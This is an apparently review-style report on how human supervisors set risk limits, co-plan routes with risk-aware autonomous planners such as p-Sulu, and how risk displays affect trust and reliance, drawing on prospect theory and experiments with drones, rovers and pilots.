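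### HAIER, an interface for p-Sulu

Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Lab developed the Human-Automation Interface for Exploration of Risks (HAIER). According to the lab's page, Siyang Chen was lead engineer of the HAIER-Psulu web application, whose name suggests a link to the p-Sulu planner. Lixiao Huang, a human factors researcher, studied people's trust in automation through the development of HAIER. The page does not describe how the interface works or report any tests of it.

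Huang and Mary Cummings, the lab's director, also wrote two works with Masahiro Ono, the first author of the p-Sulu paper. The Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center's publication list includes them as "A Mixed Analysis of Influencing Factors for Trust in a Risk-Aware Autonomy Experiment" and "Investigation of Controllability and Observability in Risk-Aware Autonomy". HAIER appears in neither title, and the list gives no participants or results. HAIER is therefore an example of an interface for a risk-aware planner, but not yet evidence that such an interface helps people choose better limits.

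### Cumulative prospect theory

People often do not choose the option with the best average result. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* gives the example of people who take $450 rather than a 50% chance of $1,100, although the gamble is worth $550 on average. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, published in 1992, explains such choices with two adjustments.

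The first turns money, or any other result, into felt value. People judge a result as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses count for more. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated,

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The second adjustment turns each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

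Here c is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When there are several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst. Each gain's weight is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. The theory weights losses the same way, starting from the worst.

In the $450 example, the certain money has a felt value of 216. The gamble has a felt value of 475 if it pays, but the 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.42, which reduces the gamble's value to 200. The theory therefore predicts that people will take the $450. UC San Diego introduces the example by saying that people feel losses more than gains, but that isn't needed to explain this choice, since neither option loses money.

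For a risk limit, the weights given to losses matter most.

| Actual chance of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 9.5% | 16% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

The 0.1% row is the least certain, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to gambles with probabilities of 1% or more. If the curve holds at 0.1%, people give that risk about eight times its proper weight, but give the equivalent 9.5% risk over 100 missions less than twice its proper weight. A supervisor could therefore choose a stricter limit when thinking about one mission than about 100. Showing the supervisor both figures would at least reveal the inconsistency.

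### Studies of people choosing under risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested whether a robot could use this theory to predict what people would do. They compared it with a common model called "noisy rational", in which a person usually picks the option with the highest average reward but sometimes makes a mistake. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(θ × average reward), where a larger θ means fewer mistakes. With two options, this model can never predict that more than half of people will pick the one with the lower average reward.

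In the first study, 30 online participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most still stopped. They did so whether or not they knew the odds, and with or without an eight-second time limit. When one option was far better, participants chose it 93% of the time.

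Kwon and colleagues call stopping at the low-risk light suboptimal, which is true only if the driver cares about nothing but the fines. A driver may also want to avoid a collision or prefer not to break the law. The choice to stop may therefore come partly from sensible concerns that the experiment's rewards left out, and not only from a distorted view of probability.

The second study asked 50 people, 36 of them online workers and 14 from Stanford, which tower of cups they would build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points every time. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most people chose the stable tower, even though it earned one point less on average.

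Prospect theory matched these choices much better than the noisy rational model, but its six adjustable numbers gave it an advantage over the other model, which has one. Kwon and colleagues also scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical values, prospect theory would have predicted the wrong tower, because it gives the 20% chance of success a weight of 26%. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit, meaning that it would learn chance patterns in the sample.

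The third study is more useful because it measured joint performance. Ten people from Stanford built towers beside a robot arm, after ten practice rounds that showed them how often each tower fell. They still chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the same cup as the person. The robot using prospect theory got in the way less, and the pairs finished sooner (p < 0.05). The evidence for this benefit is one recorded build per person with each robot. The benefit also comes from predicting a partner's next move, which is a different task from choosing the robot's own risk limit.

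In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied choices closer to route planning. They asked 82 people at a university, 68 of them in engineering and all aged 21 to 32, to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of nine trials, participants chose among three paths through a store. The slowest path took 20 minutes and passed at most one sick person, while the fastest took five minutes and passed two or three. Fast shoppers could expect better ratings and tips.

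The average score was 0.60 on a scale from 0 (always taking the slowest path) to 1 (always taking the fastest). Individual scores ranged from 0 to 1. Nobody followed the path with the best expected risk in all nine trials.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that prospect theory describes people better than expected risk or CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. They compared each person's choices with three patterns: expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive. They scored expected risk only on the first pattern, CVaR on the better match of the first two, and prospect theory on the best match of all three, so prospect theory could not do worse than the others. The average errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore show that people varied, but they are weak evidence for prospect theory itself.

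Participants rated statements such as "I commonly make risky decisions" on a standard questionnaire, and their scores had almost no relationship with the paths they took (p = 0.94). A supervisor's questionnaire score would therefore be a poor basis for setting Δ. The average questionnaire score and the average path score differed by only 0.02, well within chance, so the paper does not support the claim in the subheading of UC San Diego's article that people underestimate how much risk they are willing to take.

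Kwon's participants were more cautious than someone going by the averages would be, while Suresh's leaned towards the fast, risky path. A designer therefore cannot assume that people will be either cautious or bold.

### From students to trained operators

None of these participants was responsible for a real vehicle, and the survey choices about COVID-19 carried no real risk of infection. A trained operator makes similar decisions repeatedly, has procedures to follow and may have to explain a loss to an employer. The studies justify testing operators for the same tendencies, but the numbers fitted to these participants should not go into an operator's planner.

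There is less evidence from working operators. Stimpson, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Risk Perception for Mars Rover Supervisory Control*, compared how people ran NASA's Curiosity rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. The team first saw the wheels cracking at an alarming rate about 14 months into the surface mission (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage*). Stimpson and colleagues identified four aspects of operations that changed with perceived risk, including the distance driven and how often operators used autonomous driving.

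This shows that professionals adjust their use of autonomy when they think the danger has changed. It isn't evidence that they distort probabilities, because the wheels were damaged and a perfectly rational team would have reacted too. A comparison over time also cannot fully separate the effect of the operators' attitudes from the effects of changes in terrain or mission goals.

Layton and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution. Airline pilots were far more likely to pass close to a storm when the computer had drawn the route. If the risk that professionals accept depends so much on the tool, a planner that learns from their choices may learn the effect of its own interface.

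### Learning the person's attitude or showing the price

A planner could learn its supervisor's attitude to risk. *Design of Intuitive and Risk-Perception-Aware Robotic Navigation Algorithms* (Suresh, 2022) describes a planner that uses prospect theory to convert the dangers on a map into the risk a person would perceive, and looks for a good path on the converted map. In simulations, a learning method based on prospect theory could approximate the risk attitude behind a given path better than methods based on expected risk or CVaR. A supervisor could then draw a few routes instead of choosing a numerical risk limit.

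Suresh argues that robots need to perceive and reason like people to maintain clarity, trust and safety. However, a planner that learns a person's bias may reproduce it. With the typical curve, a planner that limited *perceived* risk to 1% would limit actual risk to about 0.13%. In the earlier example with two no-fly zones, the flight would take about six minutes longer than one with an actual limit of 1%. The planner would also underestimate large risks, so a rescue robot would treat a path with a 95% chance of failure as if it had an 85% chance.

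Defenders of learning can reply that the planner need not copy everything it learns. Kwon and colleagues' robot used people's attitudes only to predict what they would do. A planner could also keep a supervisor's strong dislike of losses, which is a legitimate preference, and correct the supervisor's distorted probabilities.

However, separating the two requires data on choices at different levels of risk. A person who treats a 0.1% risk as 0.84% makes the same choice as one who reads it correctly but considers the loss about eight times as bad. Their choices would differ at a 5% risk, which the first person would overweight only about twofold. If a supervisor has chosen only among very safe routes, the planner cannot infer whether that supervisor overweights small risks or considers the loss worse.

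The other design approach is to show the trade-offs of each limit and let people choose. The table does this for the two-zone flight, assuming that the risk is split equally and failures happen as often as the bound allows.

| Risk bound Δ | Extra time per flight compared with 1% | Extra flying per failure prevented, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – |
| 0.1% | 7 minutes | 13 hours |
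| 0.01% | 13 minutes | 111 hours |
| 0.001% | 18 minutes | 975 hours |

Each tightening of the limit adds five to seven minutes to a flight but prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. If entering a no-fly zone is as bad for the operator as 50 hours of flying, 0.1% is the best of the four limits. The supervisor can work this out even if the planner has no information about the supervisor's attitude to risk.

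This approach presents the wrong trade-offs if the planner's model is wrong, and a supervisor may still misjudge the small percentages. Comparing options also takes time, so the method suits a choice made before take-off better than one made as a storm approaches.

Suresh and colleagues' participants gave some support to both designs. One wanted to know "the top options the robot considered" and why it made its choice. But 14 of the 82 saw no point in explaining their intentions to a robot and expected it to adapt to them. These preferences don't show that either design works, and neither Kwon's group nor Suresh's asked anyone to set a risk bound.

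For planned operations, it is safer to start by showing supervisors what they would give up at each risk limit, because they can then dispute the trade-off. The planner could still use a learned estimate of a supervisor's attitude to risk to suggest which limit to consider first. Before relying on that estimate, designers could ask each supervisor for a risk limit per flight and, on another day, for a limit per 100 flights. If the two answers imply very different risks, the supervisor has no settled attitude for the planner to learn.

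## How people and planners build a plan together

Δ limits how much risk a plan may carry, but does not determine the plan's route or what it achieves. The supervisor may know that a clinic closes at noon or that a farmer is burning a field beside the route, and needs a way to add that knowledge to the plan. Designers have divided planning between person and machine in several ways, and the division affects both the quality of the plan and how well the person understands it.

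### Ways to share the work

The person can draw a path and let the machine score it, as Layton and colleagues' sketching pilots did when the computer filled in their fuel and arrival times. The machine can also suggest improvements to the drawing. Hollinger and Sukhatme, in *Trajectory Learning for Human-robot Scientific Data Collection*, do this for an underwater glider, a slow robot that ocean currents easily push off course. A scientist enters waypoints, the places the glider should pass through, and the planner looks for nearby waypoints with less risk of running aground or surfacing in front of a ship. It minimises

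D + α × R

where D is the deviation from the scientist's path, R is the risk and α sets how much the risk matters. The scientist then chooses among versions made with different values of α. In simulations, the changes cut the risk of collision by up to 51% while moving the path less than 0.8 kilometres. However, the planner measures the scientific loss only by distance, so it cannot tell whether a waypoint moved by 500 metres still reaches the algae that the scientist wants to study.

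In another arrangement, the machine proposes a plan and the person edits it. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made drives of 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes drafted by Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude had used overhead images, but the rover drivers also had ground-level images that showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route there more precisely, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. JPL says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of the first draft, because the drivers edited the route before it was sent to Mars.

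People need skill to edit a plan well. In *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025), people corrected drone plans in ordinary language. Those with no training in computing or robotics often asked for changes beyond the drone's physical limits, while experts could see directly where a path broke a spatial limit. A planner therefore has to check people's edits as well as its own plans.

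The person can also set goals, limits or weights and let the planner choose the path. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) presents a route planner for military ground vehicles that works this way. The commander can weight speed against safety, ask for the fastest route that avoids every place where the risk exceeds a set limit, or ask for the safest route within a time limit.

The person can also give the machine more freedom in some parts of the plan than in others. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system in which the operator sets risk thresholds for the parts of a mission. The system may request help when a part could exceed its threshold, and the operator can override individual parts of the plan. Bush and Wang were still building this component, so they had no results from operators.

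In all these arrangements, the person edits a simplified version of the plan, usually a line on a map, while the software works with a more detailed one. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a tool for planning jointly with AI agents, requires every edit to the visible plan to be translated into a change in the internal one. If a supervisor dragged a point on the map, p-Sulu would have to convert the move into new accelerations and arrival times.

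### Planning a walk on the Moon

On Apollo 14's second moonwalk, the astronauts had only a paper map for replanning their route. They were unsure of their position, fell behind schedule and gave up on reaching the rim of Cone Crater. In *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, Marquez and Cummings (2008) tested a computer aid for planning such walks, using terrain data from the same area.

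Their 27 volunteers, mostly graduate students, planned four routes each, with a limit of five minutes per route. A route had to avoid obstacles, pass through a designated area and cost as little as possible. The cost depended on the sunlight, because poor light makes the Moon's grey surface hard to read. There were two cost functions:

Elevation score = cos(2φ) + 2

Sun score = (cos(2θ) + 2) × (cos(2φ) + 2)

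Here φ is the sun's angle above the horizon minus the slope of the ground, and θ is the angle between the sun's direction and the direction of travel. Lower scores mean better light. With the sun 20° above the horizon on flat ground, the sun score is 8.3 for walking straight towards the sun and 2.8 for walking at right angles to it. Marquez and Cummings chose these costs because people can find a short route by eye but rarely plan around the sun.

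In the first two trials, participants placed every waypoint and the computer calculated the cost. In the last two, they placed one waypoint inside the designated area, and the computer found the lowest-cost path from the start through that point to the goal. In both cases, participants could adjust the path and see the cost change. After each trial, they answered two questions that tested their situation awareness, such as where the sun was or how the cost would change if the sun moved.

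| | Person draws, computer scores | Person places one waypoint, computer finds the path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the cheapest path (elevation score) | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Cost above the cheapest path (sun score) | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Average time per route | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly, out of four | 3.19 | 2.33 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001). The computer's help led to lower-cost routes and faster planning, but people understood the problem less well. When they drew the whole path, 81% answered at least three of the four questions correctly, compared with 41% when the computer found the path.

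The way people worked probably explains much of this. Participants who drew the path themselves spent 42% of their time adjusting it on the easier cost function and 50% on the harder one. They moved a waypoint and watched how the cost changed, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. With the computer's help, participants mostly made new paths instead, which was faster but taught them less about what raised a path's cost.

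The order of the trials weakens some of these comparisons. People always used the computer-generated paths last, because a pilot study suggested that using them first would affect how people drew their own. Practice may explain some of the time saved, and tiredness or harder questions may explain some of the lost awareness. Practice is unlikely to explain the fall in sun-score error from 15.53% to 0.25%, because the computer did nearly all of that optimising.

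The computer always found the optimal path through the chosen waypoint, so people were right to rely on it, though Marquez and Cummings also interpret the results as automation bias. The experiment shows that people understood less, which could make them slower to notice a bad path, but it didn't test this because the computer never produced one.

### What the map showed

Each participant also used one of three maps, which showed contour lines, colours for the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from each place, or both. Marquez and Cummings expected the colours to help, but found no overall effect on cost, time or situation awareness. With only 27 people split among the three maps, they could have missed a modest effect.

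Some participants said they did not know exactly how to use the colours. The colours also showed only the cost from each point to the goal, but a good waypoint also needs a low cost from the start to that point. Marquez and Cummings suggest letting users recalculate the colours from other places, though this would take more computing time.

When the computer found the path, people with contour lines on their maps spent longer on the simple elevation score than on the harder sun score, perhaps because the contours gave them something to keep adjusting. Extra information on a map can therefore take up time without improving the plan.

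In a follow-up experiment, Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, tested the same three maps with 34 people, again mostly graduate students. Each person planned six practice routes and six test routes. The four cost functions grew steadily more complicated:

- distance
- walking time, which depends on distance and slope
- energy, which depends on walking time, slope and the astronaut's weight
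- energy multiplied by a version of the sun score

The researchers also had people plan with degraded automation, because lunar maps and energy models are likely to contain errors. The 2008 experiment did not test degraded automation.

The choice of map again had no main effect. As before, people either generated whole new paths or adjusted parts of an existing one. Unexpectedly, they came closer to the best path on the more complex objectives than on walking time. One possible explanation is that the fastest path often looks like the shortest, so people stop searching too early. A designer can't judge how hard a planning problem will be for a person by counting its variables.

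### When a ready-made plan helps

The time available also matters. Marquez and Cummings review an experiment by Chen and Pritchett in which pilots planned an emergency landing path with charts alone, with a computer aid, or with a computer aid that already contained a plan. Pilots did best when they adopted the ready-made plan and worst when the aid offered no plan. Adopting the ready-made plan was not significantly better than using charts alone, but a few pilots could not produce a satisfactory path without it. Other pilots did not improve a mediocre plan or accepted wrong information from the aid.

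In another experiment covered by the review, Johnson and colleagues gave people 20 to 125 seconds to replan a route around threats. A complete route from the computer helped most when they had less than 30 seconds. With more time, its advantage shrank, and at around one minute people did worse with more help. A ready-made plan is therefore most useful when there is no time to make one, while a tool that only helps people build a plan can use up time they need.

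For less urgent decisions, a design might keep both benefits by having the computer find the path and asking the supervisor to move a waypoint or two before approving it. The supervisor would then see what makes the path inefficient or dangerous. The 2008 experiment allowed such adjustments but did not require them, so it did not test whether requiring them would preserve situation awareness.

### Searching for a missing person

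Lin and Goodrich (2015), in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, compared a person and a planner working together with either working alone. They asked 26 college students to plan 60-minute flights for a small camera drone searching for a missing person. The aim was to find the path with the best chance of detecting the person, using a map of where they were likely to be. The harder of two scenarios came from a real search for an elderly couple in Virginia and added a second map, which showed where dense vegetation cut the chance of spotting someone to as little as a third.

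Each student planned both searches in three ways, with five minutes for each: flying the drone with arrow keys in a speeded-up simulation, joining ready-made search patterns such as spirals, and using sliding autonomy. With sliding autonomy, a student could choose the endpoint for a stretch of the flight and set its duration with a slider. An algorithm filled in the path, which changed as the slider moved. For example, a student could give the algorithm 20 minutes to search the middle of the map and finish on the right, approve the result, and then plan the remaining 40 minutes. The algorithm had more freedom in choosing a path when it had more time, but less when the endpoint was far away, because travel took up some of that time.

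Meanwhile, the students had to watch a group chat, as searchers often do. A message appeared about every three seconds, and every fifth one contained a simple question for the student to answer. Lin and Goodrich measured workload from missed questions, delays in answering, and the students' own ratings.

| | Arrow keys | Search patterns | Sliding autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score (100 = best path by any student) | 59.4 | 72.8 | 94.6 |
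| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Chat questions missed | 53% | 57% | 55% |
| Average delay in answering | 10.4 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 10.9 seconds |

The algorithm working alone scored 96.1 in the easier scenario and 78.3 in the harder one, for an average of 87.2. With sliding autonomy, 23 of the 26 students outscored the algorithm in the easier scenario and 24 did so in the harder one. Students rated sliding autonomy as requiring no more effort than search patterns. The chat results are weaker evidence about workload, because students missed more than half of the questions with every method.

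The comparison with the algorithm is biased in the students' favour, because Lin and Goodrich kept each student's best path from an average of 3.3 tries with sliding autonomy. A student could use one of those tries to get the algorithm's own plan, by setting no endpoint and letting the algorithm plan the whole flight. Only 46% of the students said they had tried this.

A better algorithm also removed much of the advantage of sliding autonomy. A slower program that refined the results of several fast planners scored slightly below the average student using sliding autonomy in the easier scenario, but about five points above in the harder one. Lin and Goodrich say this suggests that better path planning may matter more than interaction. They also gave the fast algorithm one endpoint and kept the best of three tries. It scored 99.5 in the easier scenario, where only two students did better,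 and 98.6 in the harder one, where only four did. Most students gave the algorithm more instructions than it needed.

The students' endpoints helped because the fast algorithm took shortcuts and missed good paths. The students had the same maps as the algorithm, so they added no missing facts. Their endpoints could not have improved on a perfect planner's best path, because that planner could have chosen the same endpoints itself. A planner such as p-Sulu finds the best plan its model allows, so its supervisor can improve the plan only by adding something the model lacks, as the rover drivers did with their ground-level images.

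People can also help with more complicated missions, such as those in which a network of uncrewed vehicles must search for targets, track them and neutralise them. Cummings, How and colleagues found that operators who guided the planner for such a network improved its performance by up to 50%, though their guidance did not help with every kind of task.

Sliding autonomy was the better tool, and 65% of the students in Lin and Goodrich's survey thought it performed best, but 69% preferred search patterns. Some had set an endpoint in one area and then saw the algorithm route most of the flight through another because that path scored higher. A few welcomed the suggestion, while others used the slider to force the path they wanted. Sliding autonomy also had no undo button, which Lin and Goodrich call an oversight. This gives supervisors good reason not to experiment with a plan, because they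 can't easily reverse an edit.

### How an edit changes the risk

None of the planners used in the lunar and search experiments was fully risk-aware. The search algorithm came closest because it considered the chance of finding the person, and not finding them is one kind of failure. But it did not estimate danger to the aircraft or keep risk within a set limit.

| Study | What the planner optimises | Risk-aware? | Measured human performance? |
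|---|---|---|---|
| Marquez and Cummings | Sunlight | No | Yes, 27 people |
| Cummings and colleagues | Distance, time, energy, or energy and sunlight | No | Yes, 34 people |
| Lin and Goodrich | Chance of finding a person | Only for a failed search | Yes, 26 people |
| Hollinger and Sukhatme | Closeness to the scientist's path, and collision risk | Yes | No |
| Soares and Grilo | Travel time and risk from threats | Yes | No |
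| Bush and Wang | Mission goals and risk along the path | Yes | No |

The experiments are still relevant because risk is more like the sun score than like distance, in that nobody can read it off a map. In the example with two no-fly zones, the planned path stays 258 metres from each zone and carries a total risk of 1%. If the supervisor drags the path 100 metres closer to one zone, the total rises to 6.2%. Dragging it 100 metres farther away looks like an equally large edit on the screen, but lowers the total only to about 0.5%.

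Some edits add risk without changing the path. If a person adds a stop to take photographs, the aircraft reaches the storm later, when the forecast is less certain. Suppose the delay increases the standard deviation of the distance between aircraft and storm from 100 to 150 metres. With a margin of 258 metres, the risk then rises from 0.5% to 4.3%.

An edit in one place can also make the plan worse elsewhere, because all the hazards share one risk bound. In the two-zone example, trimming 21 metres from the first margin leaves so little of the 1% bound for the second zone that the whole flight takes almost four minutes longer.

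Checking each place separately would not reveal the problem. When Soares and Grilo asked for the fastest route with no more than a 50% risk in any map square, their planner produced a route with a 0.04% chance of survival. (The survival figures match the planner's risk scores only after dividing each score by 20, a step missing from the formula, so they are more useful for comparing routes than as real odds.)

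The planner should therefore recalculate the risk of the whole plan after every edit and report the change, along with any change in time. When a supervisor adds a hazard, the display should show the old plan's risk with the hazard included, and then the new plan's risk. For example, Soares and Grilo's route had a 12.06% chance of survival with a 40-minute limit. In a later test, new threats appeared along the way, and the old route's chance of survival was 4.7%. A repaired route raised it to 10.1% but took 50 minutes. If a display showed only the first and last figures, the repair would appear to have made the mission more dangerous, when it had more than doubled the chance of survival.

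The planner's speed matters too, because people learn from edits when they see the effect at once. Hollinger and Sukhatme's planner refined a path in less than a second, after a five-minute calculation that it needed only once a day. Soares and Grilo's search for the safest route within a time limit took between 1 and 27 seconds on average, except on the shortest routes. Scoring an edited path is usually much quicker than finding the best new one, so a slow planner could report the edit's risk first and suggest a better path later.

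Even a promptly displayed risk figure can mislead the supervisor. If a supervisor drags the route around smoke that the planner has no record of, and the new path passes closer to a no-fly zone, the displayed risk will rise even though the flight may be safer. The planner may also send the route back through the smoke the next time it searches for a better one. Marking the smoke as a hazard avoids both problems, because the planner can then include it in the risk of the old route and keep later routes away from it.

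## How risk is shown to the supervisor and what that does to trust

A single risk figure leaves out most of what the planner has calculated. Take the flight past two no-fly zones again, with its 1% risk bound split in the way that makes the flight shortest. The planner could show the supervisor:

- the total risk, 1%
- where the risk lies, 0.14% at the first zone and 0.86% at the second
- the cause, which is a position error with a standard deviation of 100 metres
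- the alternatives it rejected, such as a path that stays equally far from both zones, carries the same risk and takes 55 seconds longer
- how far the estimate could be off, since the risk is about 8% if the real position error is 150 metres

The last item is the hardest to supply, because the planner has to vary the assumptions in its own model. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes a simpler method, in which a robot simulates its task 100 times, compares the results with a minimum the user has set, and reports its confidence in words from "very bad" to "very good". Any error in the model affects all 100 simulations, so the robot can report "very good" confidence in a bad plan.

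Many designers sort the information shown to a supervisor with a model by Chen and colleagues, which has three levels: what the software is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. They call a display more transparent if it covers more of these levels. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, note that a supervisor who is short of time may need only the action and the likely outcome, since reading the reasons could delay the decision.

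### One plan, three displays

The same plan looks quite different as a percentage, a frequency and a map.

| Display | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "1% chance of entering a no-fly zone" | The total, which the supervisor can compare with Δ | Where the risk lies and how uncertain the estimate is |
| "1 in 100 flights like this would enter a no-fly zone" | What the risk means over many flights | The same things, and the fact that nobody has flown those 100 flights |
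| A map with the path pale at the first zone and dark at the second | That 86% of the risk lies at the second zone | The total, unless the map also prints it |

A map that shades each square by its risk can make the safer of two routes look more dangerous. Suppose one route crosses 50 squares with an independent 0.1% risk in each, and another has risk in only one square, at 2%. The first route crosses only pale squares and the second crosses a dark one, but the first has a total risk of about 5%, more than twice that of the second.

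*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) notes that showing uncertainty on a map may make the map more credible, because it is honest about the data, or less credible, if readers mistake uncertainty for unreliability.

None of the experiments in this section compared a percentage with a frequency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reviews the closest evidence, which is work by Bartlett and McCarley. Participants judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots, helped by software that gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage. None of the formats helped people use the advice better. The task was much simpler than supervising a flight, but the result is a reason not to expect much from changing a number's format.

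The display also has to show what counts as failure. In the study by Sadler and colleagues, a NASA planner that recommends diversion airports gave pilots estimates such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing. Failure meant breaking off the approach and going around, so a pilot who read this as a 45% chance of crashing would be badly wrong.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

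Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a route or leaving the planner in control. Reliance can turn out in four ways.

| | The planner is right | The planner is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accepts | Correct acceptance | Misuse |
| Supervisor overrides | Disuse | Correct override |

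Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers often report only compliance, the share of advice that people accept, which does not distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. If a planner is right 80% of the time, a supervisor who accepts everything will also be right 80% of the time but will never correct a mistake. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a better method. It records each drone operator's decision before and after the software's advice, then measures separately how well operators accept correct advice and how well they keep a correct judgement when the advice is wrong.

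Stated trust is a poor guide to whether people will delegate. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 online participants choose between letting a simulated drone decide where to search, map or fight fires and giving up points to take control. The half who believed another person was making the drone's decisions reported more trust than those who believed a robot was, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

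Among the participants with a robot, stated trust predicted delegation better when combined with how capable they thought the drone was and how much risk they thought it would take. Cautious people were less willing to delegate to a drone they saw as a risk-taker. A supervisor may therefore believe a planner's calculations and still override it because Δ seems too loose, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal the reason.

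*Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports fairly low correlations between trust and compliance in two experiments on collision advice.

### More detailed maps for search and rescue

*Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) reports two experiments at Virginia Tech on how much detail a display should contain. In the first, 25 students had up to five rounds to find a missing person in a simulated wilderness, sending out four search teams at a time. A computer model estimated where the person was likely to be, and each student used four displays of its estimates: rings around the starting point, search areas shaded by probability, a heat map, and the simulated paths from which the model had calculated the probabilities.

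| | Rings | Shaded areas | Heat map | Simulated paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Rated trust, out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Time per round (rings = 100) | 100 | 98 | 102 | 137 |

The students felt they understood the heat map better than the more detailed paths. They trusted the model more with the heat map than with the rings, but the paths didn't raise trust further. They followed the model much more closely with the heat map or the paths than with the rings. This may have little to do with trust, since four rings don't show the probability of a particular search area.

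Wang reports in the abstract that the simulated paths gave the highest decision accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Students tended to need fewer rounds with the paths than with the rings (p = 0.015), but the difference missed the threshold of 0.008 that Wang set to allow for multiple comparisons. Students with more trust also found the person sooner, but they rated their trust after each search, so success may have raised it.

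In the second experiment, 38 people supervised a drone that recommended its own search height and reported possible clues. Its reports were right 80–90% of the time, depending on its height. The most detailed display showed how the terrain and the missing person's likely location had affected the recommended height. It raised average trust to 5.45 out of 7, compared with 4.76 and 4.83 for two simpler displays, and people also felt they understood the drone better. But their scores, their workload and how often they followed its advice did not change significantly. The experiment may have been too small to detect a small improvement, but the gain in trust did not bring a large one.

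### What NASA's displays changed

In *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, Trujillo used a simulated chaotic circuit, whose output varies unpredictably within known limits, to push a drone off its path. Nine people each watched fifteen 30-second flights and rated their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the drone would arrive at the right place and time.

The simplest of the five displays showed only the drone and its planned path. The others added, one at a time, the predicted arrival error, the range of possible errors, their values as numbers, and the likelihood of each value.

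Trujillo looked for the factors that best predicted people's final confidence. Their earlier ratings, the order of the flights, their performance and their frustration all mattered. A drone that strayed far from its path lowered confidence by nine points. The type of display was not among the predictors, although Trujillo suggests that it may have affected confidence indirectly by making the deviations easier to see. Each person saw each display only three times, so the study could easily have missed an effect. It also didn't test whether confident people were more often right.

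Sadler and colleagues' study of NASA's diversion planner measured pilots' behaviour as well as their attitudes. Each of the twelve airline pilots had to find new airports for six aircraft, under time pressure, in each of six scenarios. The planner recommended a runway and showed either no risk figure, the probability of landing at the first attempt, or that probability and the reasons for it. Pilots could always look up the weather reports and airport charts behind the recommendation.

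Pilots trusted the planner least when it showed no risk figure and most when it also showed reasons. They checked the weather or charts for 62–65% of recommendations without a risk figure, but for only 28–44% with one (p = 0.015). Adding reasons made little further difference to how much they checked. According to the paper's abstract, pilots also agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but the results section reports no significant effect.

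Less checking may be a benefit, because it frees time for aircraft that need more attention. It may also reflect false reassurance, because a precise number can look as if somebody else has already checked it. The study does not show which it was, because it did not measure whether the skipped checks would have caught errors. If the planner's model is faulty, fewer checks would clearly be worse. Displaying "1–8%" instead of "1.00%" for the two-zone flight gives the supervisor a reason to look at the wind data.

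When the best available runway had only a 40–65% chance of a successful first landing, the pilots looked at other options about three-quarters of the time, whether or not they saw a risk figure. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the risk estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best airport. Listing the next-best airports with their risks would address that doubt.

### When supervisors have more to lose

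Risk can also mean what the supervisor stands to lose. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, which reports research for the US Air Force, Shaw (2022) gave 30 people $50 each before a seven-minute air defence simulation. They would lose $10 or $40 if they scored too low. Each person protected one zone with four drones, while software protected a second zone with four more.

People with $40 at stake intervened in the software's zone more often. Shaw treats this as a sign of lower trust, but people with more to lose have good reason to intervene even if they trust the software just as much.

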